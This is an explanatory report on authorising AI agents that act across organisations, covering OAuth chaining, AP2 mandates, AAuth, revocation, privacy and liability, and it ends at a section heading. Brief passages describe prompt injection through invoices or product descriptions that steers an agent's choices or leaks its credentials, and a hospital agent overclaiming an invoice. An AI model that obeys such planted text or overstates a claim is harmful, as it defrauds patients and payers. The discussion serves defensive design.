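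The insurer's agent must authenticate every request from the hospital's agent. The hospital's agent obtains its credentials, such as a token or an API key, outside the A2A protocol. The insurer's software then decides what that caller may do. A2A messages have no standard place for the identity of the user or the calling agent, so evidence of the patient's permission has to be sent in the credentials or in an extension.

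An optional extension called Secure Passport lets the calling agent attach and sign context about itself and its session. The insurer could use this to tell which agent supplied the context, but not whether the patient had agreed to anything. The insurer's agent also cannot expect to see how the hospital's agent arrived at the claim, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is built on "opaque execution", meaning that agents can work together without sharing their plans or internal tools.

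### Exchanging one company's token for another's

Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe a way to turn a token from one company into a token that another will accept. Suppose the hospital's authorisation server has already checked the patient's permission and given the hospital's agent a token. The claim then crosses to the insurer in six steps:

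1. The hospital's agent finds the address of the insurer's authorisation server, either in a published document or on a list it already has.
2. It sends its token to the hospital's authorisation server and asks for a grant that it can use at the insurer.
3. The hospital's server checks the request against its own policy, then signs and returns the grant.
4. The hospital's agent presents the grant to the insurer's authorisation server.
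5. The insurer's server verifies the signature, works out which policyholder the grant refers to, applies its own rules and issues an access token.
6. The hospital's agent uses the access token to file the claim.

The grant in step 3 might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "hospital-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "insurer-authorisation-server",
  "sub": "policy-88213",
  "scope": "file-claim",
  "exp": "60 seconds after issue"
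}
```

Sixty seconds is the lifetime in the draft's own example. The agent needs the grant only long enough to exchange it.

The insurer can check the signature because the two companies set up a trust relationship beforehand. The insurer may have installed the hospital's public keys, or may fetch them from an address that the hospital's server publishes. Either way, it must decide separately whether to trust the keys and whether to trust the hospital's authority to issue this sort of grant. It could be certain that a key belongs to the hospital and still refuse to let the hospital change a policyholder's bank details.

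The "aud" field names the intended recipient. A grant can name several authorisation servers, but Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend only one. If the grant sent to the insurer's server were also valid at a pharmacy, the insurer's server could present it there and pose as the hospital's agent.

The companies need to agree on how to identify the patient in the "sub" field, as well as on keys. The hospital uses a hospital number for the patient, while the insurer uses a policy number. The hospital's server may therefore add, remove or change fields when it writes the grant. If the insurer's server still cannot identify the patient, it must refuse.

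The power to change fields is necessary, but it means that the insurer receives the hospital's account of what the patient authorised. An attacker who took over the hospital's server could write a grant for any policyholder whose number the hospital knew, and the signature would be genuine. The insurer would be better protected if it also received the original permission, signed by the patient's agent, for instance in a record like the one in the chain delegation draft.

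The same procedure can be repeated at every company boundary. If an outside billing company handled the hospital's claims, there would be one exchange between the hospital and the billing company and another between the billing company and the insurer. The insurer would rely on the billing company's report of what the hospital said, unless the claim included the original evidence.

### Cross App Access

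Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, adapt this exchange for applications that already share an identity provider, the service that logs people in to several applications with one account. The pattern is known as Cross App Access. It suits a hospital employee who uses the same work account for a calendar and a billing application, and whose AI assistant in one needs data from the other:

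1. The employee logs in through the identity provider, which gives the assistant's application a signed statement of who the employee is.
2. The application returns that statement to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to the billing application's authorisation server.
3. The identity provider checks whether its policy allows this connection and issues the grant.
4. The billing application's server decides whether to honour the grant and issues its own access token.

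The employee does not see a separate approval screen. The organisation that runs the identity provider decides which applications may connect, which is reasonable when it also owns the data. The billing application still controls its own tokens and can refuse access.

The hospital's staff login would not work for the reimbursement. It can identify the clerk who opened the invoice, but the insurer has no reason to accept it as evidence about a patient. A national health login that both the hospital and the insurer already used for patients would be more suitable.

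Even then, the identity provider could confirm that the patient had logged in without confirming that the patient wanted this claim. The grant must identify the user, the issuer, the recipient and the application, but its scope and detailed limits are optional fields. The parties would have to require those fields and get the patient's approval before entering "one claim, Tuesday, max 120 euros".

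### Identifying the program that is calling

A grant from the hospital is not much use if another program can pretend to be the hospital's agent. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, treat an agent as a "workload", the usual engineering term for a running program that needs an identity. Their model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), combines existing standards instead of defining a new protocol. For the hospital's agent, it would work like this:

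1. The hospital assigns the agent exactly one identifier, such as `spiffe://hospital.example/claims-agent`. SPIFFE is a widely used system for naming programs in this way.
2. The hospital's software checks signals such as where the agent is running and whether anyone has altered its code.
3. If the agent passes, it receives a short-lived credential that links its identifier to a cryptographic key.
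4. The agent uses the key to prove its identity to the hospital's authorisation server.
5. The agent then goes through the cross-domain token exchange to reach the insurer.

The language model must never have access to the credentials, because a malicious sentence in an invoice might cause it to reveal them. The surrounding software stores the key and signs requests for the agent.

AIMS also requires an authorisation server to turn a person's confirmation into a grant that others can verify. If the patient clicks "yes" in the agent's chat window, that click alone does not count as authorisation. This rule would prevent the hospital's agent from treating its own report of a click as permission to claim 135 euros.

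The insurer does not repeat the checks in step 2, so it relies on the hospital having done them properly. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to let outsiders check more themselves. It points out that a key proves only that somebody possesses it, not who is operating the agent or which code is running. In the paper's prototype, the agent's owner logs in with biometrics, and the agent produces a mathematical proof that it is running a registered program, without revealing the program's private details.

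Such a proof could show that someone had replaced the hospital's agent with different code, but not that the genuine agent had misread 59 euros as 95.

### Tying approval to one transaction

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), available as an extension to A2A, starts from the user's approval instead of a company's token. Google launched it with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in late 2025, according to tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026). AP2's central record is the mandate, a signed statement of what the user authorised. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* describes the protocol as producing proof of approval that a card network, a bank or another payment system can then act on, and AP2 does not move any money itself.

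The first version of AP2 had three mandates. An intent mandate recorded what the user asked for and any limits, a cart mandate recorded what the agent had put together, and a payment mandate recorded the charge. Entersekt's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* describes a more recent design that has checkout and payment mandates, along with receipts. The newer design ties the user's approval to a specific state of the checkout, so a merchant who raises the price afterwards cannot use the old approval.

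The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* distinguishes purchases by whether the user is present. A user who is present can approve the final order, while one who will be absent signs limits in advance, and the agent can buy within them until they expire.

AP2 is for purchases, not insurance claims, but the reimbursement could use the same technique. The details of the claim would take the place of the shopping cart:

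```
appointment:  Tuesday, physiotherapy
invoice:      5520
amount:       95 euros
pay to:       patient's bank account
expires:      Thursday 18:00
signature:    (by patient)
```

The insurer would do the merchant's checks. It would verify that the signature is the patient's, that every field matches the claim it received, and that the mandate has not expired. The signature is stronger evidence than a grant from the hospital's own server because the hospital cannot produce it. The insurer would still need a reliable way to connect the patient's key to a policyholder.

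Massar's *Agentic Protocol Fragility* notes that AP2 can also keep the user's original words next to the agent's interpretation of them. If the agent turned "claim back my physio" into a claim for Thursday, whoever settled the dispute could see where the mistake had happened. The record would not prevent the mistake, but it would make it much easier to assign responsibility.

### Replay of a valid mandate

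A valid mandate can still be misused. AP2's specification covers signatures, expiry and the link to a transaction, but *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* found gaps in how software enforces these rules while agents are running. The rules did not fully account for agents retrying failed requests and often running several requests at once.

The study tested two protections in a simulation with many simultaneous requests. One let the software accept each mandate only once, and the other tied the mandate to the context in which the user had issued it. They stopped different attacks:

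| Attack on the reimbursement | Accept only once | Tie to the context |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's agent submits the mandate for Tuesday's claim twice | Stops the second claim | Misses it, because both claims match |
| An attacker attaches the unused mandate to a different claim | Misses it, because this is the first use | Stops it |

A payment system therefore needs both, and Blackburn and colleagues combine them in ChainIT's design. The software computes a hash of the exact payer, recipient, amount, fees and other details, then issues a credential that works once and only for that hash. A separate credential lets the agent log in and propose payments, but the payment system must not accept it as permission to pay.

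Neither protection helps if the agent made a bad choice before anyone signed. For example, a seller can hide instructions in a product description that lead a shopping agent to choose that product. If the price is within the user's limits, all the signatures will still be valid. The Cloud Security Alliance lists both coercion of the agent and forged mandates among AP2's vulnerabilities.

### Two proposals called AAuth

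Two unrelated proposals for agent authorisation are called "AAuth". Pat White used the name first, in May 2025, and later developed that proposal with Jonathan Rosenberg. Dick Hardt's AAuth is a new protocol with a much wider purpose.

*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) extends OAuth to agents that talk to people by phone or text message, where there is no web page to log in to. If the patient phones the hospital's agent, for example, the agent asks for their full name, date of birth and the last four digits of an identity number, and sends these to the insurer's authorisation server. If they all match one policyholder, the server issues a token limited to that person.

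The main aim is to stop a language model that has misheard or invented a detail from acting for the wrong person. A wrong combination of details will usually match nobody. Suppose the insurer has a million customers and asks only for a date of birth and four digits. A century of birth dates and 10,000 four-digit numbers give about 365 million combinations, so a random wrong one would match a real customer at most about once in 365 attempts. Asking for the full name as well makes a false match much rarer.

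This works against random errors but is much weaker against dishonesty. The hospital already has all of these details on file, so its agent could get a token even if the patient never called. Rosenberg and White let the authorisation server ask a person to approve more powerful tokens, and a claim for money should probably require that approval.

Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, gives every agent its own identifier and key, which any company can look up on the web without registering the agent first. The patient also chooses a "person server", which represents the patient, asks for consent and records what the agents do. The insurer can have its own "access server" to apply its policies. A company can choose among five arrangements, depending on what it needs to know:

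| Arrangement | What the insurer learns | Who establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent is calling | The provider that issued the agent's identity |
| Resource-managed | Which person the agent acts for | The insurer's own login |
| Person identity | Which person the agent acts for | The person server |
| Person server authorisation | The person, and what that person agreed to | The person server |
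| Federated authorisation | The person, and whether the insurer's policy allows the request | The insurer's access server |

Under the last arrangement, the reimbursement would go roughly as follows:

1. The hospital's agent asks the insurer for permission to file the claim and includes a token that identifies the patient.
2. The insurer replies with a signed description of the access required, tied to the agent's key.
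3. The hospital's agent sends this description to the patient's person server.
4. The person server checks the request against the task the patient approved, and asks the patient if necessary.
5. It then contacts the insurer's access server, which applies the insurer's rules and issues a token.
6. The hospital's agent receives the token and uses it to file the claim, signing the request with its own key.

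Because the insurer signs the description in step 2, an attacker cannot substitute a different company's system while the patient is deciding.

The person server also holds a "mission", a description of the task in ordinary language. In Hardt's design, the insurer does not receive the mission because it lacks the context to interpret it. Only the person server has the patient's instructions, the earlier requests and a way to ask the patient. This is consistent with the argument for checking intent near the start of the chain, where somebody can still ask whether "my physio" meant Tuesday.

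Hardt's tokens do not list the earlier agents in a delegation chain either. Hardt argues that the insurer already knows which party is calling and cannot evaluate the agents further back. Leaving them out also protects the patient's privacy. The person server authorises every handoff and keeps the full record.

This makes routine claims simpler but disputes harder. An insurer that suspects fraud would need records from the person server, which represents the other side, to find out how the claim reached it. The insurer would also have to decide which person servers to trust. Hardt acknowledges that a person server is a valuable target for attackers, since one break-in could affect everything the patient's agents can do.

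### What is in use and what is only proposed

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF. A working-group draft has more support because a group of participants has agreed to develop it, but it can still change or fail. A finished standard becomes an RFC.

| Mechanism | Status | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| A2A signed cards | Optional part of version 1.0 | Support in A2A's software kits |
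| Cross-domain token exchange | In the queue for final editing as an RFC in August 2026 | The two published OAuth standards it combines |
| Cross App Access | Working-group draft, May 2026 | The single sign-on systems it relies on |
| AIMS | Adopted by an IETF working group; renamed in September 2026 | SPIFFE and many of the OAuth standards it uses |
| AP2 | Version 0.2.0, April 2026 | Open-source code and sample programs |
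| Hardt's AAuth | Individual draft, version 11, September 2026 | A detailed specification |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | Expired in April 2026 | An outline, with parts of the token request unfinished |

AP2 had more than 60 partner organisations by early 2026, according to tianpan.co, but that count does not show how many payments use the protocol. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that Hardt's proposal is now an input to work outside the IETF, at the OpenID Foundation.

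AIMS depends on several documents that are themselves unfinished. WIMSE, the working group responsible for AIMS, is writing common standards for the identity of programs. None of its documents had become an RFC when API Evangelist reviewed them. SPIFFE, the older system that much of this work is based on, is already widely used.

### Build a new protocol or extend OAuth?

The strongest reason for a new protocol is that OAuth was designed for applications that developers usually register with each service in advance, while agents often discover which services they need only after they have started work. Each service also gives the application its own identifier, so one insurer can't recognize a hospital's agent by the identifier another insurer gave it. Hardt points to the Model Context Protocol, which adopted OAuth and soon needed a way for agents to register automatically. Automatic registration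 saved work, but an agent still received a different identifier from every server.

Hardt also argues that OAuth gives the patient no representative. The authorisation server belongs to the company whose data or service the agent is trying to use. In the cross-domain exchange, the hospital's server and the insurer's server negotiate over the patient's claim, each applying its own company's policy. A person server would give the patient a place to set limits, see every request and withdraw permission. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also finds fundamental mismatches between OAuth 2.0 and what agents need, but that finding does not settle whether to extend OAuth or design a new protocol.

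The best argument for building on existing standards is that most of the necessary parts already exist, and engineers have spent years finding their faults. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo calls the problem an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. Lombardo, who helped write AIMS, complains that proposals for agent identity keep reinventing token formats and credential management. A hospital that already uses OAuth, for example, could add one exchange with its insurer without replacing the rest of its login system.

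Extensions may also answer some of Hardt's objections. One lets OAuth applications use a web address as their identifier and publish their details there, so an agent could have the same identity at every company without registering first. Another, OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, lets a service sign a description of an operation that needs further approval. That resembles the signed description in Hardt's protocol, which Hardt considers too great a change for OAuth. Both extensions are still drafts, but they weaken the claim that OAuth cannot adapt.

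These extensions have no equivalent of the person server, the most distinctive part of Hardt's design. Each extension also gives companies another choice, so two companies could follow the standards and still be unable to exchange a claim. Hardt makes this criticism of GNAP, an earlier alternative to OAuth that leaves developers with dozens of decisions about formats and procedures. A new protocol can fix those choices for everyone, but only if enough companies adopt it.

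Lombardo cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake as evidence that the existing parts work. All three now let outside programs prove their identity with short-lived credentials instead of fixed API keys. This is good evidence that one company can recognise another's software, but weaker evidence that it can check a delegation from a patient.

Extending OAuth is more practical for the hospital and the insurer, because they deal with each other regularly and can agree in advance on keys, patient identifiers and the meaning of "file a claim". They should add the patient's own signed permission so that the insurer does not have to rely only on the hospital's word. Hardt's approach is more useful when a patient's agent finds a new clinic or insurer in the middle of a task, before the two companies involved have been able to make arrangements with each other.

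## What still prevents these checks from working across vendors?

Suppose the hospital and the insurer have exchanged keys and can convert each other's tokens. The insurer's agent can then verify every signature on the 95-euro claim, but the handoff can still fail in ways that signature checks can't detect. For example, the two companies may interpret the words in a grant differently.

### One scope, two meanings

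Suppose the patient's agent gives the hospital's agent a grant with the scope "approve-claim". In the hospital's system, that scope lets a program confirm that a treatment took place and release the invoice, but in the insurer's system it lets a program commit the insurer to pay. The hospital's agent passes the scope on unchanged, and the insurer's software accepts it because the text matches, so an agent that was only allowed to confirm a physiotherapy session can approve the hospital's own bill.

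The rule of narrowing, Scope(i+1) ⊆ Scope(i), assumes that both sets draw on the same list of actions. Here the hospital's set is {confirm treatment, release invoice} and the insurer's is {accept claim, commit payment}. As text, the two scopes are identical. As actions, they have nothing in common, so the subset test has no useful answer until somebody supplies a translation, T, from the hospital's terms to the insurer's:

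Scope(insurer) ⊆ T(Scope(hospital))

If T translates "confirm treatment" as "attach evidence" and translates no term as "commit payment", the insurer's software will refuse the approval. It should also refuse any term that T does not cover. But a person has to write T, and a mistake in it can give an agent more authority than it should have without invalidating any signature.

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that a restriction must keep its meaning when it passes between systems. For example, a policy that limits disclosure to one approved recipient must also bind the other agents that receive the data and the tools those agents use to send it. Zhou and Zhang note that MCP and A2A standardise the login between two systems but standardise permissions only as coarse scopes, so two companies could follow the protocols exactly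 and still disagree about what "approve-claim" permits.

Writing a separate translation for each pair of companies soon becomes impractical. Twenty hospitals and ten insurers would need 200 translations, but only 30 if each company translated its terms into one shared vocabulary. That vocabulary also has to change over time. If a new version expands "settle-claim" to include advance payments, every old grant with that scope would permit them too. Each grant should therefore include the version of the vocabulary it uses.

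Narrowing may also be the wrong test for some of what happens at a company boundary. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), the draft minutes of a July meeting in Vienna, record Justin Richer's objection that crossing a boundary often expands an agent's rights within a limited area. For example, the insurer may let its agent search earlier claims for signs of fraud, which the patient could never do. The subset test should therefore apply only to what the agent does in the patient's name, and the insurer's software should separately check the permissions the insurer grants.

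### Withdrawing consent when copies are in use

At 10:00 the patient withdraws permission for the claim. By then the hospital's agent and an outside billing company each have a copy of the grant, and the insurer's authorisation server has issued its own access token based on the hospital's assurance. The hospital's server can stop issuing grants immediately, but it cannot cancel the insurer's token.

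If nobody tells the insurer, the token works until it expires. The table is based on the assumptions that the agent gets a new token each time the old one expires and can open one record per second.

| | Token that lives one hour | Token that lives five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Longest use after withdrawal | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Average use after withdrawal | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Longest use if the agent also has an unused 60-second grant | 61 minutes | 6 minutes |
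| Records it could open in that longest case | 3,660 | 360 |
| Tokens it needs in an eight-hour day | 8 | 96 |

The average holds if the withdrawal is equally likely at any point in a token's life. The 60-second grant adds a minute because the agent could exchange it for a new token just before it expired. Three agents with copies could together open three times as many records.

Token lifetimes can also add up along the chain. Suppose the hospital, the billing company and the insurer each accept the previous company's token and issue a new one that lasts five minutes. An agent that exchanges each token just before it expires could keep its access for 15 minutes after the withdrawal, or for three hours with one-hour tokens. To prevent this, the grant needs a field for when the patient's permission ends, separate from the grant's own 60-second expiry, and no company should issue a token that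 outlasts that permission.

The insurer's other option is to check online, asking each issuer just before paying whether its grant is still valid. With three grants and 100 milliseconds per answer, this takes 300 milliseconds if the insurer asks one issuer at a time, or 100 if it asks all three at once. That delay hardly matters for one claim, but an agent that opens ten records per second, with three grants to check for each, would generate 30 queries per second.

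Outages are a bigger problem than delay. If the three issuers' servers are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are up at once about 99.7% of the time. About three claims in a thousand would have to wait, because the insurer must not pay when it cannot finish a check. An outside company also learns from each query that the insurer is handling a claim for this patient.

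A reasonable compromise is to use tokens that expire after five minutes for reading, and to check online that the authority is still valid before any payment or disclosure. The authority could still be withdrawn in the gap of perhaps a second between the check and the payment, so the companies need to agree on when a withdrawal comes too late to stop the payment.

Neither method can recall what an agent has already passed on. Zhou and Zhang point out that a subagent may keep working after the agent above it has changed its plan, and that a saved result can remain after access to its source is lost. For instance, the insurer would still have the patient's invoice. At the Vienna meeting, Pamela Dingle warned that revoking a session is much harder than starting one, especially if the agent is no longer available. If the hospital's agent passes the claim to a billing agent and then shuts down,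 it can't forward the cancellation. So the hospital's software, rather than the agent, should keep the list of who received a copy.

### What a full chain gives away

To verify every link, the insurer may need to know which clerk opened the invoice, which internal agent looked up the appointment and which outside company prepared the claim. The insurer could use what it learns about the hospital's suppliers and costs in the next price negotiation. A criminal who obtained the same record would know whom to impersonate.

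Flanagan's (2026) main worry in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* is that the identifiers companies exchange to establish trust in an agent could also let them connect one person's activities across unrelated services. The paper gives the example of a traveller who needs a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and allows for a secret job interview. Somebody who sees the traveller's instructions to the agent learns much more than somebody who sees only visits to airline websites.

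If the hospital removes the internal links, the insurer can still see that the patient allowed 120 euros and that the claim is for 95, but it can't check whether the agent that filed the claim had permission to handle this patient's records.

Selective disclosure is a way to reveal some fields of a signed record and hide the rest:

1. The issuer adds a random number to each field and computes a hash of the two together.
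2. It signs the list of hashes, not the fields themselves.
3. The hospital's agent sends the insurer the signed list, along with the field and random number for each item it wants to reveal.
4. The insurer computes those hashes again and checks that they appear in the list.

Without the random numbers, the insurer could hash the names of all the hospital's employees and see which one matched.

With this method, the hospital could reveal the action, amount and expiry of every grant but hide the names. The insurer could then test narrowing at each step. But the insurer needs each agent's public key to verify the signatures, and a key that an agent uses repeatedly identifies it almost as well as a name. Using new keys for every claim would avoid this, but then the insurer couldn't tell whether it accepts an agent or whether that agent's credentials have been withdrawn. The signed list can also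 reveal who the patient is, because two companies that receive the same list can match their copies. To prevent this, the issuer would have to prepare a different list for each recipient.

The hospital could simplify the reimbursement by signing one link that covers everything its own agents did. The insurer would see a chain from the patient to the patient's agent, the hospital, and then the insurer. The hospital would keep the internal record and put its hash in the claim, so that it couldn't alter the record later without the insurer noticing. The insurer would have to trust the hospital's internal checks, but it could hold the hospital to a contract. However, the hash wouldn't prove that the record was complete or force the hospital to produce it in a dispute.

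### Chains that branch and rejoin

Suppose a patient's claim combines 95 euros from the hospital and 25 from a pharmacy, so the insurer's agent receives two chains of permission. If the patient then withdraws the pharmacy's permission, insurer software that treats the claim as one chain must either reject the whole claim or ignore the withdrawal.

VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, treats the grants as a network and lets a principal revoke one connection at a time. An agent where several chains meet keeps its access as long as at least one independent path still leads back to a valid authorisation. The insurer's agent would therefore keep its access through the hospital. Its remaining authority should be only what the surviving paths allow:

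Authority = union, over all valid paths, of (Scope(0) ∩ Scope(1) ∩ … ∩ Scope(n))

The union combines what the separate paths allow. The withdrawal removes the pharmacy's 25 euros and leaves the hospital's 95. If the software checked only that some path was still valid, it might pay the full 120.

A union gives the wrong answer when an action needs two permissions at once. A claim for a knee brace might require the hospital to disclose the prescription and the pharmacy to disclose the receipt. Losing either permission should stop the claim, so the record has to show whether the agent needs one path or both. Zhou and Zhang write that such systems depend on coordinated state and agreed revocation rules, among other things. A single company can keep the whole network on one server, but the hospital, the pharmacy and the insurer would each see only part of it.

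Some steps may not produce a delegation record. In a reply to a proposal for auditing agents, the engineer Kieran Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which one step relies on a cookie or an API key. If the pharmacy's old billing system logs in to the insurer with an API key, the insurer can see that the pharmacy called but not that the patient agreed. The pharmacy could attach the patient's signed grant, but the insurer would need a separate way to confirm that the grant belonged to that request, because the key does not connect the two.

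### Agents that work for months

A patient might let an agent claim for every physiotherapy session in the coming year. South treats this kind of lasting authority, where work continues while the user is away, as a separate use case. The agent's tokens may last only minutes, so the software has to renew them without the patient. Over the year, the hospital may replace the agent's model, give it new tools or change its billing company.

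Flanagan reports that a session at the IETF's November 2026 meeting discussed confusion between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running copy. A year-long grant to one running copy ends when the hospital restarts the program, while a grant to the software in general may cover later versions that the patient would not have approved. The patient could give the software a standing grant and, as Zhang and Zhang propose, have it suspended after any change the grant does not allow for. The hospital would have to report such changes honestly, because the insurer cannot see them.

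The insurer may also need to find the responsible party long after the credentials have expired. At the Vienna meeting, Naveed Ihsanullah argued that an audit is only worth building if it can identify who was responsible for an agent. He added that the credentials in current proposals exist only while the agent is running. If the patient disputes the March claim in November, the signature may lead to a program the hospital deleted in June. The chain therefore needs a lasting owner, such as the hospital itself, and a record that survives mergers and changes of supplier.

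### Who pays for a valid mistake?

Suppose the patient's agent writes down the wrong day, every later check passes, and the insurer pays 95 euros for Thursday's appointment, which the patient's employer had already covered. The signatures identify the agent that wrote "Thursday", but not who should repay the insurer. It could be the patient, the company that supplied the patient's agent, or the hospital, if its agent could see the employer's payment and filed the claim anyway.

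Flanagan suggests that settling liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents. In Vienna, Thomas Hardjono asked whether the proposed framework would address ownership for legal liability purposes and said that the American Bar Association was interested, but the draft minutes record no answer to his question.

Existing law settles some cases. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, if several organisations are responsible for the same unlawful use of personal data, each can be liable to the patient for the full damage, and one that has paid in full can recover the others' shares. So if the hospital's agent wrongly sent a full medical history and the insurer wrongly used it, the patient would not have to work out each one's share of the blame. The hospital and the insurer would still need evidence to settle those shares between themselves, and these rules do not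 decide who bears an ordinary 95-euro overpayment.

A contract between the hospital and the insurer could fill much of that gap. One sensible rule would put the loss on whoever introduced the error:

| Error | Who would bear the loss | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's agent wrote "Thursday" when the patient meant Tuesday | The supplier of the patient's agent | The patient's own words and the signed grant |
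| The hospital's agent claimed 95 euros for a 59-euro invoice | The hospital | The invoice and the signed claim |
| The insurer paid after it had received the patient's withdrawal | The insurer | A signed receipt showing when the withdrawal arrived |

The first row shows a weakness in this approach, because the hospital and the insurer cannot impose the rule on the supplier of the patient's agent, which is not a party to their contract. The insurer could accept only agents whose suppliers had signed similar terms, but that would shut out many patients.

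The rule also needs logs that both companies accept. Suppose the hospital's log shows that it forwarded the withdrawal at 10:00, while the insurer's shows a payment at 10:05 and the withdrawal arriving at 10:07. The message may have been slow, one clock may have been wrong, or somebody may have edited an entry. A signed receipt from the insurer would settle this. If the hospital got no receipt within a few seconds, it would know to send the withdrawal again or telephone.

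The companies could also send hashes of their records to an independent log whose entries can't be changed once added. This would prove that a record existed at a certain time and that nobody had altered it since. It would not prove that the record was true, or that a company had submitted every record it should have.

### What NIST and the IETF have done

Kühlewind (2026) addresses these disputes in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, the proposal that Sweeney replied to. Kühlewind argues that system logs and authorisation records each capture part of what happened, but companies have no common way to connect a user's intent, the delegation chain and the resulting action. AUDIT would define a shared format for audit records and a way to pass the necessary context along with each request. The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) aims to let an investigator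 reconstruct the path from the user's intent to the final action, even if the chain changed along the way.

Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to discuss forming a working group. The IETF declined the first request on 6 July 2026, but AUDIT got a session at the November meeting in San Francisco. According to the IETF agenda, the session covered three use cases and the difference between logging and auditing, with 30 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter. The rules barred presentations of draft solutions, so the session could not give the hospital and the insurer a log format to use.

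In February, NIST NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies how they identify agents and which standards they use. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026), responding to a separate NIST request for information about securing AI agent systems, warned of a gap between the detailed answers that agent systems expect from identity software and what companies have put in place. In October, NIST published the blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The post can guide designers, but it does not require two companies to accept the same tokens, nor does it define "approve-claim" for them.

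NIST's project also leaves out some of the hardest cases. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, although later phases may. An insurer might get useful guidance on agents from a hospital it already knows, but less on an agent from a clinic it has never dealt with.

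### Are competing drafts part of the problem?

Many drafts exist, but Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reports that nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity by the middle of the year. In the email thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati told AUDIT's proponents that their plan overlapped considerably with the work of existing IETF groups. In AAuth, Hardt uses the word "mission" for the description of a task, and a second proposal also ties authorisation to a mission. George Fletcher raised that second proposal in Vienna, and the minutes describe the overlap between the two as unclear.

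An insurer that accepts three formats needs three sets of verification code, each with its own bugs. If it accepts only one, it may have to replace that format a year later. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) proposed a common baseline for delegation, revocation and auditing in March because companies lacked one, but the draft expired in September. *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* (Hayes) reports that the IETF declined in July to set up a group on how agents find one another, and contrasts the organisation's caution with the momentum behind the 12 drafts.

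The votes in Vienna point to a more basic disagreement, though. That meeting considered a working group on communication between agents, and the chairs took a show of hands on several questions:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Should the IETF form this group? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the proposed scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
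| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most participants wanted a group despite the rival drafts, but they did not accept its proposed scope. One proponent pointed out that some people may have voted no because they found the scope incomplete, not wrong. The last two rows suggest that implementers are also in short supply, since more than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement the result. Stephen Farrell wanted the group to wait for a working demonstration that agents can pass such complicated authorisation information safely, which choosing one draft now would not provide. Grace Rachmany suggested that what others called fragmentation might simply be early experimentation.

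If all vendors used one token format, the insurer's software would be cheaper and safer, and the format could standardize how a branching chain is recorded. It would not define what the hospital means by "approve-claim", make a withdrawal of authority arrive instantly, or establish who repays 95 euros. The hospital and the insurer can write terms for these issues into their contract now, and keep them if they later change the token format.

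## How do these checks compare with human approval?

People also act on delegated authority, and organisations have rules for this that resemble the checks on agents. Software can apply some of these rules more reliably than people do, but others depend on memory, reputation or fear of punishment, which agents don't have in the same form.

### Rules for people who act for others

Under a maker-checker rule, one employee enters a payment and another approves it. The rule is a form of separation of duties, which prevents one person from completing a sensitive transaction alone. An employee who invents a supplier can get a payment approved only if a colleague misses the fraud or joins in. Auditors count such rules as internal controls. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) sets the framework for these controls in US federal agencies, and the latest revision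 gives managers more guidance on fraud and improper payments.

A signing limit caps the amount one person can approve. In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, a company lets its finance director approve payments to suppliers of up to $100,000, but anything above $25,000 needs a second approver. A $60,000 transfer therefore needs two people, although it is within the director's limit.

The law also restricts how far authority can travel. An old Latin maxim holds that a person with delegated power cannot delegate it again. A legal textbook reproduced in Chest of Books' *Sec. 37. Duty Of Agent To Obey Instructions* gives the reason, which is that the principal chose this particular agent and expects that agent to do the work. California's *Civil Code section 2349* turns the maxim into a list of exceptions. Unless the principal has forbidden it, an agent can delegate in four cases "and in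 no others":

- the act is purely mechanical;
- the agent cannot perform the act, but the sub-agent lawfully can;
- delegating such powers is the local custom;
- the principal has specially authorised it.

If the insurer accepts claims only from hospitals, the patient's agent could rely on the second case to pass the claim to the hospital's agent. It could also rely on the fourth, because the patient's grant allows two handoffs.

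Under *California § 2350*, an agent who appoints a sub-agent without authority becomes the sub-agent's principal, and the original principal has no connection with the sub-agent. Under *California § 2351*, a lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the original principal just as the first agent does, and the first agent is not responsible to third persons for what the sub-agent does. California enacted section 2350 in 1872, so it does not settle how a court would treat a program.

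AI agents can follow a similar rule if each grant of authority includes a count of the handoffs it still allows. This limit is stricter than the law because it has no exception for mechanical work, so an agent with no handoffs left can't even use a subagent to format a form. Software can also refuse an unauthorised handoff before it happens, while a court decides afterwards who was responsible.

### A medical handoff that researchers have tested

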